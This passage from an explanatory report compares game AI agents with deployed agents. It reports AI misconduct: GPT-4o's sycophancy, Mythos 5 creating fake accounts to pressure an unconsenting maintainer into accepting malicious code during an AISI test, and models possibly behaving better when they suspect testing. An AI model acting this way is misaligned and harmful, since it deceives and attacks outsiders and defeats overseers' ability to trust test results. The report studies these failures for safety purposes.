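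The word "cannot" is difficult to apply to a language model. Developers can tell the keeper to avoid mental health, but a determined player may get it to talk about the subject anyway. If one such conversation were enough to lose the exemption, hardly any character that talks freely would qualify. A court might instead ask whether the developer had taken serious steps to prevent these conversations. It is also unclear whether directing a player to a crisis line counts as discussing self-harm. If it does, a game could lose the exemption for using one of the most useful safeguards.

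If SB 243 covers the keeper, the operator must tell players that the keeper is an AI whenever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. It must tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

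The operator is whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in California. On a Fortnite island, this is probably Epic, which runs the service and controls the filters, though a lawyer could argue that the creator shares the role. A developer selling its own tavern game would find it harder to argue that the operator's duties fall on its model supplier.

### Disclosure in Europe and emotional risk in China

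Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Companies that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

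A tavern keeper with an AI icon should easily satisfy this. Without the icon, compliance depends on the game. Players of a solo adventure know that no one else is playing, but players in a multiplayer game with voice chat could reasonably think a person was playing the keeper. The exception for obvious cases would hardly apply to an agent that passes for human, as Cicero did. Article 50 is not limited to speech, so it may also apply to a silent opponent that a company disguises as a human player.

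Chinese regulators have paid more attention to emotional dependence. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, providers would have to tell users they are talking to an AI and, after two hours of continuous use, remind them to pause. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

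The draft would probably cover a tavern-keeper character that comforts players, but perhaps not one that only passes on rumours about dragons. Human takeover is the most demanding requirement, because Epic's automatic referral would not meet it and a small studio would need trained staff available whenever people could play. Drafts often change before adoption, so these terms are better evidence of what worried the regulator than of what operators must do now.

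### Signs of enforcement

Epic threatens to ban creators and Valve threatens to remove games, but there seem to be no public cases of either doing so because of what a language-model character said. Neither appears to publish how many reports it receives about such characters or how it resolves them. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the rules work, because the lack of known penalties could mean that the safeguards are effective, that few players report failures, or that the platforms act quietly.

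SB 243 also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. No court appears to have decided how the exemption for games applies. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports should provide some of the first official figures on how companion chatbots deal with people at risk, but exempt games will not have to file them.

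## Comparison with agents deployed outside games

Most of the failures described so far came from players pushing an agent or from tests that left out conditions the agent later met. The same causes explain much of what went wrong when OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025 and when Anthropic had a language model run a small shop. They explain less of what happened in a July 2026 security test, when a model acted against people who had never chosen to deal with it.

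### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

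A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen. The total reward for a reply is

R = w · P + (1 − w) · U

where P is its score on the main signal, U is its score from user ratings, and w is the weight of the main signal. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the honest reply only while w is above about 57%. Cutting w from 70% to 50% reverses the preference, even though both signals still score every reply exactly as before.

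Forza's Drivatars also picked up bad habits from users, but they copied what people did, whereas GPT-4o learned what people approved of. GPT-4o's fault is harder to spot in the data than ramming in a recording of a player's driving, because a thumbs-up for flattery looks the same as a thumbs-up for a good answer.

Before release, the new model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

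The live trial was unlikely to catch the fault because, like the new reward, it relied largely on what users liked. KRAFTON had the opposite experience with its AI teammate, when testers' rankings exposed a flaw in the company's own score. A studio therefore can't simply trust people over numbers. It needs some testers whose job is to judge whether a reply is good for the user, and their objections need enough weight to delay a release.

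The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Users had the old version back about four days after the full release.

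OpenAI said behaviour problems could now block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to test for flattery and, for some updates, to let volunteers try them early. This would be closer to DeepMind's opt-in for AlphaStar than to the April release, which OpenAI had not announced in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Project Vend: customers who could bargain

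In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius then sold at a loss. Customers also talked Claudius into giving out many discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up about 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An operator should therefore not assume a problem is fixed because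 the agent has promised to change.

Some of the losses happened without any pressure from customers. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. The customers were also not typical, because they tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could, as did many of the players who talked to Darth Vader in Fortnite. Claudius refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so it was much better at resisting dangerous requests than requests that would lose it money.

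The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius also got customer records, a web browser and a display of the purchase cost of each item. Anthropic instructed it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, and added a second agent to act as Claudius's chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

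The required research seems to have helped more than the chief executive did. After the chief executive was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, as overlapping filters on a talking character do.

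It is hard to tell how much more robust Claudius became. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same phase, and its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Discounts could have fallen partly because fewer people asked for them. Anthropic could have separated this effect from greater robustness by reporting discounts as a share of requests.

New tricks still worked on the agents. An employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name for the chief executive. Claudius then confused the naming vote with an election and announced that a member of staff had become its chief executive. In another case, both agents were ready to agree a contract for onions at a fixed future price, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When attacks from its own staff slowed, Anthropic let Wall Street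 Journal reporters try to manipulate the agents. Bringing in new people was a good way to find flaws the first group had missed.

Claudius had no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. This limit did not depend on Claudius resisting anyone, and it gave someone the chance to stop bad purchases, though some, such as the metal cubes, still went through.

### A security test that reached outsiders

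The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. In July 2026, it gave several models a security exercise on a simulated network. It deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise by proposing a malicious change to a real open-source project and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to get other people to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI's *Incident Report* says the investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

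The maintainer and the other people the agent targeted had not agreed to take part in a test. This is a much more serious failure of consent than in Cicero's trial, whose players had at least chosen a game in which people lie to each other. AISI could only contact those affected afterwards and work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions began on 25 July, but AISI discovered them only on 28 July because nobody had built a monitor to watch the exercise as it ran. Once its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, AISI stopped every run within about an hour.

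AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, a faulty prompt in some runs made it appear impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agent not to deceive people. But the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, since Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

AISI's researchers later replayed the incident with a simulated internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person, so a test that only asked the model what was right would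 have missed the problem. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also tested eight models on 100 other simulated exercises, several times each:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
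| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

Later Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than GPT-5.5. However, Opus 4.8's measured rate may be too low because it ran out of working memory in most of its runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Opus 5.5 never attacked in 300 runs, but its true rate could still be about 1%.

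According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement in Anthropic's models came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The AISI researchers say they cannot separate the two.

### When the agent suspects a test

In only 2% of the simulated runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Its successors considered this much more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases.

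In the blind trial, DeepMind hid AlphaStar so that people would play normally, whereas AISI has to hide the test so that the agent will behave normally. Small details can reveal what is hidden in either case, such as the matching game counts that helped to expose AlphaStar. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the organisation by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

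If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, the result can be badly misleading. The rate of misbehaviour that testers observe is

observed = s · a + (1 − s) · b

where s is the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test, a is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and b is how often it misbehaves in the others. Take s as 96% and a as zero. If the agent misbehaved in half of the runs where it suspected nothing, testers would see a rate of only 2%. Running more tests helps slowly. Out of 300 runs, just 12 would be free of suspicion, and 12 runs without a failure would leave b as high as about 22%.

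The 96% figure does not show that this is happening, because an agent can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would have. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that suspicion of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether suspicion made those choices better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of suspicion.

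Agents also make the opposite mistake of treating real people as part of a simulation. Mythos 5 did this in July, often for poor reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was not human. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model writes that its surroundings are fake.

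The case for freezing a policy is weaker for a language model that can recognise tests, because the model could behave well before release and badly afterwards without changing. Test results still need to be compared with live results. The Hearthstone agent did worse live because of faults its simulation had missed, but a model that recognises tests could do worse live even if the simulation were otherwise perfect.

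### Other limits on what transfers

**Reversibility.** Rocket League's operator can cancel a match and leave everyone's rating unchanged. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, but it could not undo a decision that someone had made on the new version's advice. Waiting for a scheduled update, as Turn 10 did with Forza's Drivatars, is therefore much harder to justify outside games. Keeping an earlier version ready is just as useful there as in games, and so is having a quick partial fix. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reduced the harm before the rollback began.

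A defence that is good enough for a casual game may be inadequate for an agent that handles money or writes software, because criminals can profit from attacks that few players would bother to develop. Rare failures also matter more outside games. With 500 million weekly users, a fault that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 would harm 5,000 people a week. The KataGo attacks are relevant because they showed that an agent with a very high average win rate can still have a weakness that an attacker can exploit almost every time.

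**Breadth of action.** GT Sophy could only drive, so its smooth staged release is weak evidence that staging alone would make a general agent safe. Mythos 5 did its damage during a test, before the question of a wider release arose. But the games showed that limits on what an agent can do work better than instructions about what it should do, and the July incident strongly supports this. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI had paused its riskiest security tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around the end of September, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

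Control of an agent deployed outside games can be divided among several parties. In the July incident, Anthropic had made the model, AISI was running it, GitHub hosted the project and a stranger maintained the project. In four earlier incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Such cases resemble Nexto in Rocket League more than the Darth Vader agent, which Epic could correct by itself.

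Complete logs, like those of the Generals.io agent, are less useful when there are too many to read. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude examined more closely, finding no further cases as serious.

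A transcript can also mislead its readers. Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged one of those incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch such behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. As in games, overseers do best to check what the agent did to the world around it, such as sending a message to a stranger.

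### Are games too simple to be useful?

A sceptic could argue that games teach us little about capable general agents. Most game agents have one task and a fixed set of moves, and they do not model whether anyone is watching them. Mythos 5 planned over many steps, invented identities and found reasons to disregard evidence that it was attacking a real person. No racing agent could have failed in that way, and a perfect record in a game would not show that a general agent was safe.

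Two problems recur both in games and outside them. Users put pressure on agents by ramming Drivatars, lying to a character about a quest, bargaining with a shopkeeper or rewarding flattery. Agents also face conditions after deployment that their tests did not cover. Someone who knew only the game cases could have warned OpenAI against relying on users' approval and Anthropic against letting customers negotiate their own discounts.

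This reply works well for GPT-4o and Project Vend but only partly for the July incident. That incident did involve a gap between test and use, since AISI's precautions had suited earlier models and AISI had not revised them quickly enough. But users did not pressure Mythos 5 into attacking. Instead, the agent put pressure on people so that it could complete its task. Cicero is the closest case from games, and it could mislead only the six other players in its game.

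Games have produced much more evidence about what people do to agents than about what agents do to bystanders. Studios could help fill that gap by running an experiment on a closed server, with volunteers who know what kind of experiment it is. They could give a language-model character a quest that it cannot finish by permitted means, count how often the character deceives players who have no part in the quest, and afterwards restore anything those players lost.
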